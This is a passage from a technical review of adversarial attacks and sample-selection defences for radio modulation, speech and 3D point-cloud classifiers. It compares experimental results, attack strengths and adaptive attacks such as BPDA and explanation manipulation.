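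### The disagreement with 2021

The two experiments share a basic design but recommend different subsamplers, and a good deal changed between them:

| | Yi and El Gamal | Jameel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | RadioML2016.10b | RML22 |
| SNR range in the averages | −20 to 18 dB | 0 to 20 dB |
| Norm in the attack | L2 | L∞ |
| Rankers | trained once | retrained after each selection |
| CNN ranker | ordinary | complex-valued |
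| Highest accuracy under attack | uniform | ResNet ranking |

The 2021 and 2024 results mostly agree on the guessing attacker. In both, the holistic subsampler loses the most, the ResNet ranking is the most accurate of the learned ones, and uniform selection does well. The results differ on the informed attacker, against whom uniform selection had the smallest average loss in 2021 but the largest in 2024.

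The most accurate method without an attack also changed, from uniform selection in 2021 to the ResNet ranking in 2024. The choice of norm cannot have caused this, since it matters only under attack. The range of SNR levels probably does not explain it either, because Yi and El Gamal found uniform selection best or close to best across their whole range. Retraining the rankers may have improved the learned lists, although Ramjee and colleagues gained less than 0.25 per cent from it.

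That leaves the data as perhaps the most likely cause. Discarding half the samples raised Ramjee and colleagues' accuracy on clear signals by almost 8 points on the old data, but it lowers accuracy on RML22. Subsampling seems to have corrected something in the old data that is absent from the new. Still, nobody has changed one factor at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

A replication could settle the matter, but none appears to have been published by October 2026. Liu and colleagues, surveying defences for modulation classifiers that month, mention a method that finds harmful sample positions by measuring how much each one contributes to the decision, but they do not mention subsampling by rankers. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) also finds harmful positions this way, using Shapley values, a measure of contribution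 from game theory. Neither paper repeats the comparison between a full and a subsampled classifier.

### Keeping the choice secret

Based on the gap between the two attackers, Jameel and colleagues propose that the system change its subsampler at random over time and tell the base station and the receiver of each change over a secure channel. An attacker who knows everything else would still have to guess which subsampler is in use.

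At 16 dB, secrecy raises accuracy by 2.66 points, from 88.4 to 91.06 per cent. The benefit is larger when averaged over SNR and rate. A receiver that always uses the ResNet ranking loses 8.55 per cent of its accuracy once the attacker finds out which ranking it uses. One that rotates through all five rankings loses 4.46 per cent on average against an attacker who guesses, but part of this gain is offset because the other four rankings were less accurate than the ResNet ranking to start with.

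A base station that can tell the receiver which subsampler to use over a secure channel could use the same channel to announce the modulation, leaving the receiver nothing to classify. That message would be only one bit longer, since naming one of ten modulation types takes four bits and naming one of five subsamplers takes three. The proposal therefore saves effort only if the subsampler changes much less often than the modulation.

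The receiver doesn't need to tell anyone which samples it keeps, because the base station transmits all of them regardless. The receiver can therefore choose its subsampler with a private random number generator. This would also work for a military receiver listening to a hostile transmitter, with which it can't share a secret. The defence would still be vulnerable to a perturbation aimed at all five candidate subsamplers at once, which the 2024 experiment did not try either.

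### Where an example starts

An index set such as {2, 4, 6, …} has meaning only relative to an example's first sample. Both radio experiments add the perturbation directly to stored examples, so the attacker and receiver automatically agree on which sample is first. Flowers and colleagues call this direct access. They consider it useful for measuring the worst case but less realistic, because it assumes the attacker has broken into the receiver's signal processing.

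The effect of a timing error would depend strongly on how the receiver subsamples. An informed attacker might perturb only the 64 even-numbered samples that a uniform subsampler keeps. If the perturbation arrives one sample late, all of it falls on odd-numbered samples, which the receiver discards. If it arrives two samples late, it falls on kept samples again. At a rate of 1/8, only one in eight starting positions would hit any kept samples. A learned list has no such regularity, so most errors would leave a partial overlap. Averaged over all possible errors, a repeating perturbation confined to k positions hits k/128 of the kept samples, whatever the list, but with uniform selection any single error tends to hit nearly all of them or nearly none.

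Besides hitting the right positions, the attacker must time the perturbation correctly, because each change was computed for one particular moment of the signal. Flowers and colleagues measured the effect of mistiming on classifiers that used all 128 samples. With a perturbation 12 dB below the signal, a shift of four samples, half a symbol, raised accuracy under attack by as much as 20 per cent. A frequency offset of only 0.1 per cent of the sampling rate also raised accuracy under attack, by about 10 per cent. Any receiver can therefore get part of the protection that a subsampled receiver might have over the air.

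The channel is a further obstacle. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* finds that a perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver affects only that receiver, so an attacker who wants to affect several must design a common perturbation for them. Jameel and colleagues illustrate their scenario with three receivers (indoors, outdoors and in a vehicle), whose channels would all differ. They cite *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020), which builds the channel and a limit on transmitted power into the attack, but they describe no channel between their own attacker and the receivers.

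Speed also limits the Carlini-Wagner attack, which needs a complete example before it can begin and then many gradient steps. At ten million samples per second, 128 samples last 12.8 microseconds. A jammer who adds to the signal in transit would be too late, and a relay would have to hold the signal back while it computes the perturbation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dismiss perturbations computed for each packet as impractical for this reason in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, a study of classifiers that recognise individual transmitters by their hardware flaws.

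Universal perturbations solve all of these problems for attackers except the one posed by the channel. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) found that a slight shift in timing neutralised an ordinary perturbation. It then computed a new one over many random shifts, for the attacker to broadcast in a continuous loop. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) tested a universal perturbation on real radios. They sent it from a separate device with random delays, and it lost only a moderate part of its effect.

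Ma and colleagues tested a compromise in software, using recorded signals. Their attacker synchronises using the first two of the eight identical preambles that open each packet, then starts to transmit. This attack did better than broadcasting without synchronisation, and with more power it approached the effect of perfect alignment. Even when the attacker had trained on different devices and a different network, a perturbation with 1.6 per cent of the signal's power caused 81.7 per cent of packets to be misclassified.

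Nobody seems to have tried such a perturbation on a subsampled modulation classifier. The attacker would not need to know the index set or the start of the example, so neither a secret subsampler nor a timing error would protect the receiver much. However, the attacker would waste some power on samples that the receiver discards.

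## Removing the samples that hurt: Shapley values computed on the received signal

The learned subsamplers in the two radio experiments fixed their index sets before any attack. In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues propose a receiver that chooses its samples after an attack has begun. They call the method SHAP-AFT, short for Shapley additive explanations with adversarial fine-tuning. A detector first decides whether the signal is under attack. If it is, the receiver scores each sample position by how much it helps the classification, removes positions with negative scores and briefly retrains the classifier on the rest. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had presented a simpler version in *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification*.

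### The Shapley value of a sample

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are samples, and the winnings are the probability that the classifier gives to the correct modulation type. Suppose an example has only two samples, and that a neutral reference value stands in for any sample that is absent:

| Samples present | Probability of the correct type |
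|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Sample 1 | 0.60 |
| Sample 2 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.40 |

A sample's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the probability over the two orders in which the samples can be added. Sample 2 raises the probability by 0.10 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.05. Sample 1 raises it by 0.50 if it comes first and by 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.30, the difference between the probability with both samples and with neither. This property is called completeness.

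For a set F of inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every subset S that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Ranking samples by zeroing them measures only the effect of removing a sample from a nearly complete signal, so it can disagree with the Shapley value even about the sign. Suppose the probabilities are 0.30 with neither sample, 0.40 with sample 1 alone, 0.10 with sample 2 alone and 0.45 with both. Sample 2 then has a Shapley value of −0.075, but removing it lowers the probability from 0.45 to 0.40, so a negative Shapley value does not guarantee that removing the sample helps.

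### Expected gradients

With 128 samples, each an I and a Q value, there are 2²⁵⁶ subsets, far too many to evaluate. Dong and colleagues therefore approximate the Shapley value by the expected gradient:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Here x′ is a reference example drawn from a background set, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The receiver picks a random point on the straight line from x′ to the received example, finds how fast the output changes with input i at that point, and multiplies this rate by the difference between the two examples' values of input i. It averages the product over many draws, then adds the I and Q scores for each position.

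Expected gradients also satisfy completeness, but they can divide the total differently from Shapley values. For the function x₁x₂², with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while expected gradients give 1/3 and 2/3. The scores also depend on the choice of reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such scoring method rests on choices like these and that its scores have no meaning apart from them. Dong and colleagues draw their references from attacked examples, so their scores compare a sample with its counterparts in other attacked examples, not with a clean signal.

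### The "negative information" argument

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, is never negative. Dong and colleagues want a measure that can be, because an attack makes classification harder. They define

C(X; Y) = D(X) − D(X|Y),

where X is the classification task, Y is the attack, and D is a difficulty that rises with the classifier's loss. An attack that raises the loss has a negative C by definition. The formula gives the damage a name but does not locate it.

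To find the samples that hurt, they write the probability of the correct type as a baseline plus one contribution per sample. They argue that without an attack the contributions are generally positive, because all the received samples help. An attack makes some contributions negative, and removing those samples should restore much of the lost probability.

For a linear classifier, the second half of this argument is sound, because the score is a sum of contributions and dropping the negative ones must raise it. The first half is doubtful even for a linear classifier. Take the earlier classifier that adds up 128 samples, each equal to μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 5μ. It errs on only 1.2 per cent of signals, but each sample has a 42 per cent chance of pointing towards the wrong class, so about 54 of the 128 would have negative contributions with no attacker present. Dong and colleagues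 test only signals above 7 dB, where the noise is weaker. At 7 dB, a sample in the linear case has about a 1 per cent chance of pointing towards the wrong class. But a 64-QAM signal can pass through stretches that look like 16-QAM, and these count against the correct answer even without noise.

As evidence, Dong and colleagues plot the scores of labelled examples at three attack strengths, including zero. As the attack grows stronger, the scores fall and more of them turn negative. Completeness alone would produce much of this pattern. If the 11 modulation types are equally common, each example's scores for the correct type sum to p − 1/11 on average, where p is the mean probability of the correct type. Any attack that lowers p therefore lowers the average sum, whichever positions are responsible.

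Wang and colleagues counted 73, 78, 64 and 60 positions with negative Shapley values, out of 128, as the attack grew stronger. They scored only misclassified examples, where the correct type has a low probability whatever the cause of the error. Examples misclassified because of noise would probably have many negative values too. Scoring some of those would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the attack.

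### One index set for each attack

The receiver averages the scores over 330 labelled, attacked examples and finds the m positions with the most negative averages. It then removes those same positions from every example it classifies during that attack. It cannot score an unknown signal this way because the calculation needs the correct label. The resulting index set is learned, like those of the ranker models, but its data come from the attack in progress.

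Dong and colleagues kept some of the positions with negative Shapley values because a sample that hurts one modulation type may help another. They do not give the value of m. Wang and colleagues removed every negative position at the two higher attack strengths, which halved the signal.

The labelled examples are the hardest requirement to meet. Someone has to transmit signals of known modulation, and the attacker has to perturb them in the same way as the real traffic. A hostile transmitter would not cooperate, and a friendly one could probably announce its modulation instead, as with subsampler changes sent over a secure channel. The method does not need many examples, though. Reducing the number from 330 to 165 or 40 barely changed accuracy up to a perturbation limit of 0.075. At 0.1, accuracy fell by 4.95 per cent with 165 examples and 8.69 per cent with 40.

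The defender also needs 330 attacked examples as references, 2,000 for fine-tuning and 400 for validation. It can produce the fine-tuning data in advance by attacking its own classifier. The detector uses another 35,200 examples for training and testing.

### Gains in accuracy and the strength of the attacks

The experiments use RadioML2016.10a, which has 220,000 examples of 11 modulation types and is related to, but smaller than, the dataset in the 2021 experiment. Three of the four attacks limit the L∞ norm of the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the sign of the gradient, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same as BIM from a random starting point. The fourth is the Carlini-Wagner attack.

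Against BIM, SHAP-AFT raised accuracy over the undefended classifier by about 15, 38, 49 and 51 per cent at limits of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. At the highest limit, the gain was about 25 per cent against FGSM and 34 per cent against PGD. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, SHAP-AFT beat the other defences by more than 20 per cent. All these differences are presumably in percentage points.

The two iterative attacks were weaker than their limits suggest. BIM took ten steps of 0.001 to 0.004, depending on the level. PGD always took ten steps of 0.001, from a starting point at most 0.3 times the limit away from the signal. The largest change that either could make to any input number was therefore well below the limit:

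| Stated limit | Largest change, BIM | Largest change, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.0175 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.0325 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

In the PGD attack, the gradient steps add at most 0.01 at every level, and only the random part grows. This may help explain why SHAP-AFT held up steadily as the PGD limit rose.

The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only 5 to 20 iterations, with its confidence parameter at 0. This parameter sets how far the wrong class must lead for the attack to succeed. A value of 0 allows perturbations that barely cross the boundary between two classes, and a small change to the signal or the classifier can undo them, although Dong and colleagues call 0 the strongest setting.

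The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven. Dong and colleagues trained the adversarial training baseline on perturbations with a limit of 0.025, then tested it at up to four times that limit. They fine-tuned SHAP-AFT at 0.025 too, but SHAP-AFT also used an index set based on labelled examples of the current attack. Against PGD at 0.025, adversarial training with PGD was competitive with SHAP-AFT.

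### Removal or fine-tuning

To separate the two parts of the method, Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned a classifier on attacked examples without removing any positions. SHAP-AFT did better, by a margin that grew with the strength of the attack. They plot this margin but don't state its size.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on clean examples instead, and report an overall gain of 15 to 20 per cent under FGSM. Under weak attacks, fine-tuning alone did about as well as fine-tuning with removal, so most of the gain there came from the fine-tuning. Removal gave a clear advantage only under stronger attacks. Even that advantage is uncertain, because they describe all the classifiers as receiving examples with the harmful positions already removed. If so, the classifiers trained on complete examples were at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the attack.

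Neither paper tests whether the Shapley scores are a good way to choose positions. A test would need to compare the results with those of a classifier fine-tuned in the same way after removing the same number of positions at random or at regular intervals. This comparison matters because uniform selection beat every learned list in Yi and El Gamal's experiment.

### What an informed attacker could target

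No attacker in either paper knew about the removal. Dong and colleagues' algorithm generates all the attacked examples before it chooses the positions and fine-tunes the classifier. The perturbations target the original classifier with complete examples. This attacker knows less than the guessing attacker of the earlier experiments, who knew that the receiver subsampled.

An attacker who discovered the index set could concentrate on the remaining positions, as with any fixed list. Researchers have built attacks of this kind against defences that remove points from three-dimensional scans. SHAP-AFT also has two points of attack that a list chosen in advance does not.

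The detector is probably the easier part of the defence to attack. It correctly passes about 97 per cent of clean signals and catches nearly all PGD attacks at medium and high strength, but fewer Carlini-Wagner attacks. Any signal it passes goes to the original classifier with no samples removed, so an attacker who fools both the detector and the classifier bypasses the rest of the defence. Both are neural networks, so the attacker can add their losses and follow the gradient of the sum.

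Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) test their own radio defence in this way in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*. Their classifier has a second output that flags attacks, and they train it on attacked examples. Their PGD attack continues until the classifier is wrong and the flag is off. When the perturbation had the same power as the noise, the flag caught 68 per cent of attacks. At a tenth of that power, it caught 80 per cent. The printed algorithm pushes signals away from the "attacked" label, but the accompanying text says it pushes them away from the "benign" label, which would make the attack easier to detect.

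The scores are the other target. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) states the general problem: find a nearby input x′ that

maximises d(φ(x′), φ(x)), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε₂,

where φ is the list of scores and d measures how far they have moved. The attacker changes the explanation as much as possible while the classifier's output stays nearly the same. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which such attacks produced almost any pattern of scores.

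An attacker can also change the model's prediction and control the scores at the same time. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes an attack called ADV², which causes a misclassification and then adjusts the input until its scores resemble those of a clean input, defeating detectors that look for unusual scores. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) extends the idea to a single perturbation that works on many inputs. This version is more relevant to SHAP-AFT, which averages its scores over hundreds of examples.

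Completeness only slightly limits what such an attack could do to SHAP-AFT. If the attack lowers the probability of the correct type, the sum of the scores must fall, but the attacker may still influence which positions go negative. For example, if four positions have scores of −0.20, −0.10, 0.08 and 0.13, reversing their order leaves the total at −0.09, but the receiver would now remove the two positions it should have kept.

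To steer the scores by gradient, the attacker has to differentiate a gradient. This fails in networks made only of units that output either zero or their input, because the slope of these units is constant between jumps and its derivative there is zero. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* assumes smooth units for its analysis. The modulation classifier in SHAP-AFT contains an LSTM layer, which is smooth, so the attacker would have a usable gradient.

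A cruder attack needs no such calculation. The receiver learns its list from labelled transmissions, and an attacker who recognises these could perturb them differently from the real traffic, or leave them alone, so that the list doesn't suit the attack on the real traffic. Published attacks on scores mostly concern images, and nobody appears to have tried either approach on a radio defence.

### Adversarial training and denoising

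Adversarial training adds no separate detector or filter, so an ordinary attack using the trained classifier's weights already takes the whole defence into account. It is known to perform poorly against attacks that differ from those used in training. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) address this with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new conditions. They paired five attack methods with eleven surrogate classifiers, trained on 50 of the 55 pairs and tested on the other five. The test signals also came from a different dataset, with seven modulation types.

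Without adaptation, the error rate was 79.6 per cent after ordinary training, 66.0 per cent after adversarial training and 53.6 per cent with meta-learning. Random guessing would give 85.7 per cent. With ten labelled examples of each type from the new dataset, plus unlabelled ones, the meta-learned classifier's error rate fell to 39.1 per cent. This adaptation used 70 labelled examples in total, compared with 330 in the main SHAP-AFT tests. The attackers used surrogate models and did not design their perturbations around the defence.

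Liu and colleagues clean the signal instead of discarding any of it. They train a network to predict clean signals from mixtures of those signals and random noise, so it needs no attacked examples. They tested it on 24 modulation types at 10 dB and compared it with a classifier adversarially trained with PGD. At their chosen setting, accuracy without an attack was 70.00 per cent, about 10 per cent higher in relative terms than with adversarial training. Under the strongest Carlini-Wagner attack, it was 61.25 per cent, compared with 32.12 per cent for adversarial training. Accuracy was lower under PGD, falling from 42.30 to 37.10 per cent as the attack's limit rose from 0.1 to 0.2. Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training.

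Liu and colleagues do not describe any attack computed through the denoiser, and their results suggest that there was none. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD, should reduce accuracy at least roughly as much as PGD at the same limit. Yet the denoised classifier was more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD at all five limits, for instance 46.73 per cent against 42.30 at a limit of 0.1. This would make sense if the attacks targeted the classifier alone and the denoiser then altered the perturbations before they reached it. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the adversarially trained classifier faced attacks on its own weights. If it did, the comparison favours the denoiser.

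| Defence | Attack | Result | Attack designed around the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample removal, Dong and colleagues | BIM, limit 0.1 | Accuracy about 51 points above no defence | No |
| Denoising, Liu and colleagues | Carlini-Wagner, 9 iterations | 61.25% accuracy; adversarial training 32.12% | None described |
| Built-in detector, Zhang and colleagues | PGD at noise power | 32% of attacks missed; adversarial training nearly 100% | Yes |
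| Meta-learning, Owfi and colleagues | Five unseen combinations | 53.6% error; adversarial training 66.0% | No |

The datasets, attack strengths and measures differ too much to rank the four defences by these figures. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count an attack as defeated if the classifier flags it, even though a flag does not reveal the modulation. But theirs is the only result in the table that was tested against an attacker who tried to defeat the defence itself.

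## Speech and three-dimensional scans: selection tested against adaptive attacks

Researchers have tested selection on speech and three-dimensional scans against attackers who know the classifier's weights and build the selection step into the attack. The speech defences keep samples at regular intervals and interpolate between them, while the scan defences choose which points to discard separately for each input.

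### Detecting attacks on speech

An attacker can add a quiet perturbation to a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as a chosen phrase, such as "browse to evil dot com", while a listener still hears the original sentence. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) detects such recordings by comparing two transcripts, one of the recording as received and one of a copy that has been downsampled from 16,000 to 6,000 samples per second and then interpolated back to the original rate. It flags the recording if the character error rate between the transcripts exceeds a threshold. This rate is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

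The detector relies on perturbations being more fragile than speech. In one example, downsampling turned the attacker's phrase back into most of the original sentence. The recogniser still uses every sample to produce the first transcript, so the selection can only check that transcript, not protect it from the perturbation.

Hussain and colleagues tested the detector on 100 recordings and an attacked copy of each. When the attacker did not know about the detector, the detector was 100 per cent accurate against three attacks that aimed for a chosen phrase. One of these used perturbations designed to survive room acoustics, but downsampling still disrupted them. Accuracy was 88 per cent against a universal perturbation, which garbles the speech without aiming for a particular phrase and so changes the transcript less.

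An attacker who knows about the detector has to make both transcripts match the target phrase τ. The adaptive attack therefore minimises

ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the recogniser's loss for the target phrase and g is downsampling followed by interpolation. Each time both transcripts match the target, the attack shrinks the perturbation by a fifth and continues. Hussain and colleagues tested five transformations in this way. The last column below gives the average size of the largest change to a sample once detection had fallen to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Sample values run from about −32,768 to 32,768.

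| Transformation | Detection, unaware attacker | Largest change that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81 |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 92 |
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 215 |
| Downsampling | 100% | 342 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 2,167 |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 2,461 |

Downsampling made the attacker use a perturbation 4.2 times as large, but this perturbation was still slightly quieter, relative to the speech, than the background noise of a quiet room. The last two transformations, which rebuild the recording from a compact description of the voice or of what the ear perceives, required far larger perturbations than downsampling did.

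The factor of 4.2 probably overstates how much larger a perturbation must be for an attack to succeed. Both transcripts matched the target exactly for only 78 per cent of the recordings. When the published algorithm never succeeds, it keeps its last perturbation, and these failed perturbations presumably stayed at the initial limit of 500. If so, the successful ones averaged (342 − 0.22 × 500)/0.78 = 297, or 3.7 times the undefended figure.

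The adaptive attack also tended to make the transcripts of an attacked recording agree more closely than those of an ordinary one. The area under the detector's curve, which is the chance that a random attacked recording has a larger difference between transcripts than a random ordinary one, fell to 0.31. A detector that flagged close agreement would have scored 0.69, although an attacker who expected this could allow a few differences.

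### The gradient of a fixed selection

Uniform downsampling is easy to attack because it is linear. Suppose a recording has five samples and the defence keeps the first, third and fifth. After interpolation, the recogniser receives

x₁, (x₁ + x₃)/2, x₃, (x₃ + x₅)/2, x₅.

Let g₁ to g₅ be the gradients of the loss with respect to these five numbers. The gradient with respect to x₃ is then g₃ + g₂/2 + g₄/2, because x₃ contributes to three of the five numbers. The gradients with respect to x₂ and x₄ are zero. These values are exact, and standard software computes them automatically.

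Hussain and colleagues first tried a cruder method that treats the transformation as if it changed nothing. In the five-sample case, this gives x₂ the gradient g₂, although x₂ has no effect on the second transcript, and it underestimates the effect of x₃. The method defeated quantisation and filtering with small perturbations but needed large ones to defeat downsampling. They therefore wrote a version of the resampling step with a proper gradient and used it to get the results in the table.

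### Downsampling before speaker recognition

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested downsampling on systems that identify who is speaking. The system receives just the downsampled and restored recording, so the attacker has to fool it only once. The table shows accuracy on ten speakers when the attacker ignores the downsampling. The second column gives the ratio of the speech's power to the perturbation's, so a lower figure means a stronger perturbation.

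| Attack | Power ratio | No defence | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| FGSM | 28.5 dB | 42.3% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 32.8 dB | 0% | 0.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 0 | 53.0 dB | 6.5% | 77.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 20 | 42.1 dB | 0% | 39.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 50 | 30.4 dB | 0% | 0.7% |

Downsampling works well against the Carlini-Wagner attack when the perturbation only just crosses the boundary between two speakers. It fails when the attack is set to make the wrong speaker win by a clear margin, even if the attacker knows nothing about the defence. These stronger perturbations have about 180 times as much power as the ones that barely cross the boundary, but less than a thousandth of the speech's power. The single-step FGSM uses more power than PGD and does much less damage, so perturbation power alone does not explain the results.

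Chen and colleagues did not run an adaptive version of PGD on this system because ordinary PGD already left the defence with almost no accuracy. They ran adaptive versions of the weaker attacks, and all except SirenAttack, which searches without gradients, made downsampling less effective. SirenAttack also became more effective when they raised its limit from 0.002 to 0.02.

The most informative comparison uses a second system with 251 speakers. Chen and colleagues trained it on attacked recordings, once with downsampling built in and once without, and then attacked each version through its complete pipeline:

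| Attack | Adversarial training | With downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.67% | 95.32% |
| FGSM | 75.20% | 70.14% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 58.19% | 51.44% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 53.83% | 44.06% |

Downsampling had almost no effect on accuracy without an attack, but lowered it by nearly 10 points under the strongest attack with a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit, reduced accuracy to zero with and without downsampling. It needed about 18 per cent more perturbation power with downsampling, a much smaller increase than in the detection experiment.

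Interpolation may explain part of the loss. If an attacker under an L∞ limit of ε raises two neighbouring kept samples by ε, interpolation also raises every value between them by ε. The attacker has fewer samples to perturb but can still move every value the system receives by the full limit, as long as the perturbation varies smoothly. The speech, meanwhile, has lost its fine detail. A radio classifier trained directly on the kept samples avoids this effect because it uses no interpolation.

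*SEC4SR* (2021), a platform for testing speaker recognition systems, reports that most transformations become less effective under adaptive attacks but that some become more effective. In the latter cases, the adaptive attack made poor use of the attacker's knowledge of the defence, since an informed attacker could always run the unaware attack instead. Chen and colleagues traced one such failure to a poor approximation of the gradient of speech compression.

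### Removing points from a scan

A three-dimensional scanner records an object as a point cloud, an unordered set of points on its surface with three coordinates each. PointNet, a standard classifier, computes a set of features for every point and keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points. Only a small subset of the points supplies these values, so removing many of the others does not change the classifier's answer.

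Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, compared two ways of discarding points before classification. Simple random sampling gives every point the same chance of being dropped, and in the main test it dropped 500 of 1,024. Statistical outlier removal looks for points that stand apart from the surface. For each point i, it computes dᵢ, the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, and keeps the point if

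dᵢ < mean + α × standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the points. Zhou and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1. For example, if nine points have an average distance of 1 and a tenth has 2, the mean is 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the threshold is 1.43, so the rule drops the tenth point.

Their complete defence, DUP-Net, follows outlier removal with a network that adds points to restore a dense surface. They tested all three defences on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories, with attacks computed on PointNet alone:

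| Attack | No defence | Random sampling | Outlier removal | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Points shifted | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Points added singly | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| Three clusters added | 0.7% | 92.0% | – | 87.6% |
| 200 points removed | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 43.7% |

Outlier removal does better than random sampling against shifted points because the attack moves some points well off the surface, and the distance rule removes them. Neither method helps when the attacker removes points, since the defence then discards even more of the object. Random sampling's 92.0 per cent accuracy against the cluster attack is higher than its accuracy without an attack, which suggests that the cluster attack was tested on an easier set of objects.

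Zhou and colleagues also gave the clouds with shifted points to PointNet++, a later classifier, which classified 89.5 per cent correctly with no defence. Replacing the classifier therefore protected against this attack better than DUP-Net did. Adding DUP-Net in front of PointNet++ lowered its accuracy to 84.3 per cent.

Such results encouraged an early belief, stated in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019), that point cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues also expected attackers to have difficulty bypassing outlier removal because it is not differentiable.

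### When the selection has no usable gradient

Defensive distillation blocked gradients without removing the damaging perturbations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls this effect obfuscated gradients and reports that new attack techniques circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls gradients "shattered" when a defence makes them missing or wrong, for instance by including a non-differentiable step.

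Attackers usually get around a shattered gradient with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). An attack computes the loss in a forward pass through the defence and classifier, then computes the gradient in a backward pass. BPDA uses the real defence in the forward pass but replaces it with a similar, smooth function in the backward pass. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged.

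Suppose, for example, that a defence rounds an input of 0.6 to 1, and the classifier errs once the rounded value reaches 3. A tiny change to the input does not alter the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and gives an ordinary attack no direction in which to change the input. If the attacker treats rounding as the identity in the backward pass, the gradient points upwards. Four steps of 0.5 then take the input to 2.6, which rounds to 3, and the classifier errs.

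The replacement has to resemble the real step. Chen and colleagues found that the identity function worked as a replacement for variable-bit-rate audio compression, which altered the recordings little, but failed for constant-bit-rate compression, which altered them more. They regard the failure as a shortcoming of the approximation and leave finding a better one to future work.

Outlier removal is easier to differentiate through than rounding. Kept points pass through unchanged, so their coordinates still have gradients, while dropped points have none because small movements do not bring them back. These gradients are exact as long as the perturbation is too small to change which points the rule keeps. As with magnitude ranking, they miss only the jump when a point enters or leaves the selection.

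*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to attack DUP-Net. At each step, the attack runs outlier removal, records which points remain, and treats that list as fixed while it computes the gradient. It then moves the points and runs the removal again. The upsampling network is differentiable, so it needs no special treatment.

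| Attack computed on | Accuracy of DUP-Net | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| Classifier and upsampler | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Complete defence | 0.0% | 1.62 |

Including only the upsampler in the attack reduced accuracy by less than 10 points. Also including the removal step eliminated the remaining 74.7 points, so the selection had been the main obstacle, but only for an attacker who ignored it. The perturbation became about twice as large. A norm of 1.62 spread evenly over 1,024 points moves each point by 0.05 on axes that run from −1 to 1, and Sun and colleagues judge the altered objects almost indistinguishable from the originals by eye.

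They did not report adaptive results for outlier removal or random sampling alone. Zhou and colleagues' own paper gives some evidence on random removal. They trained a version of PointNet that randomly drops half its inputs just before it takes the largest feature values, and attacks on this network reduced its accuracy to 0 per cent. They concluded that such a layer cannot imitate real point removal. The result could also mean that random removal offers little protection once an attacker can compute gradients through it, although the paper does not specify whether the network kept dropping inputs during the attack. A stronger attack on random selection averages the gradient over many draws.

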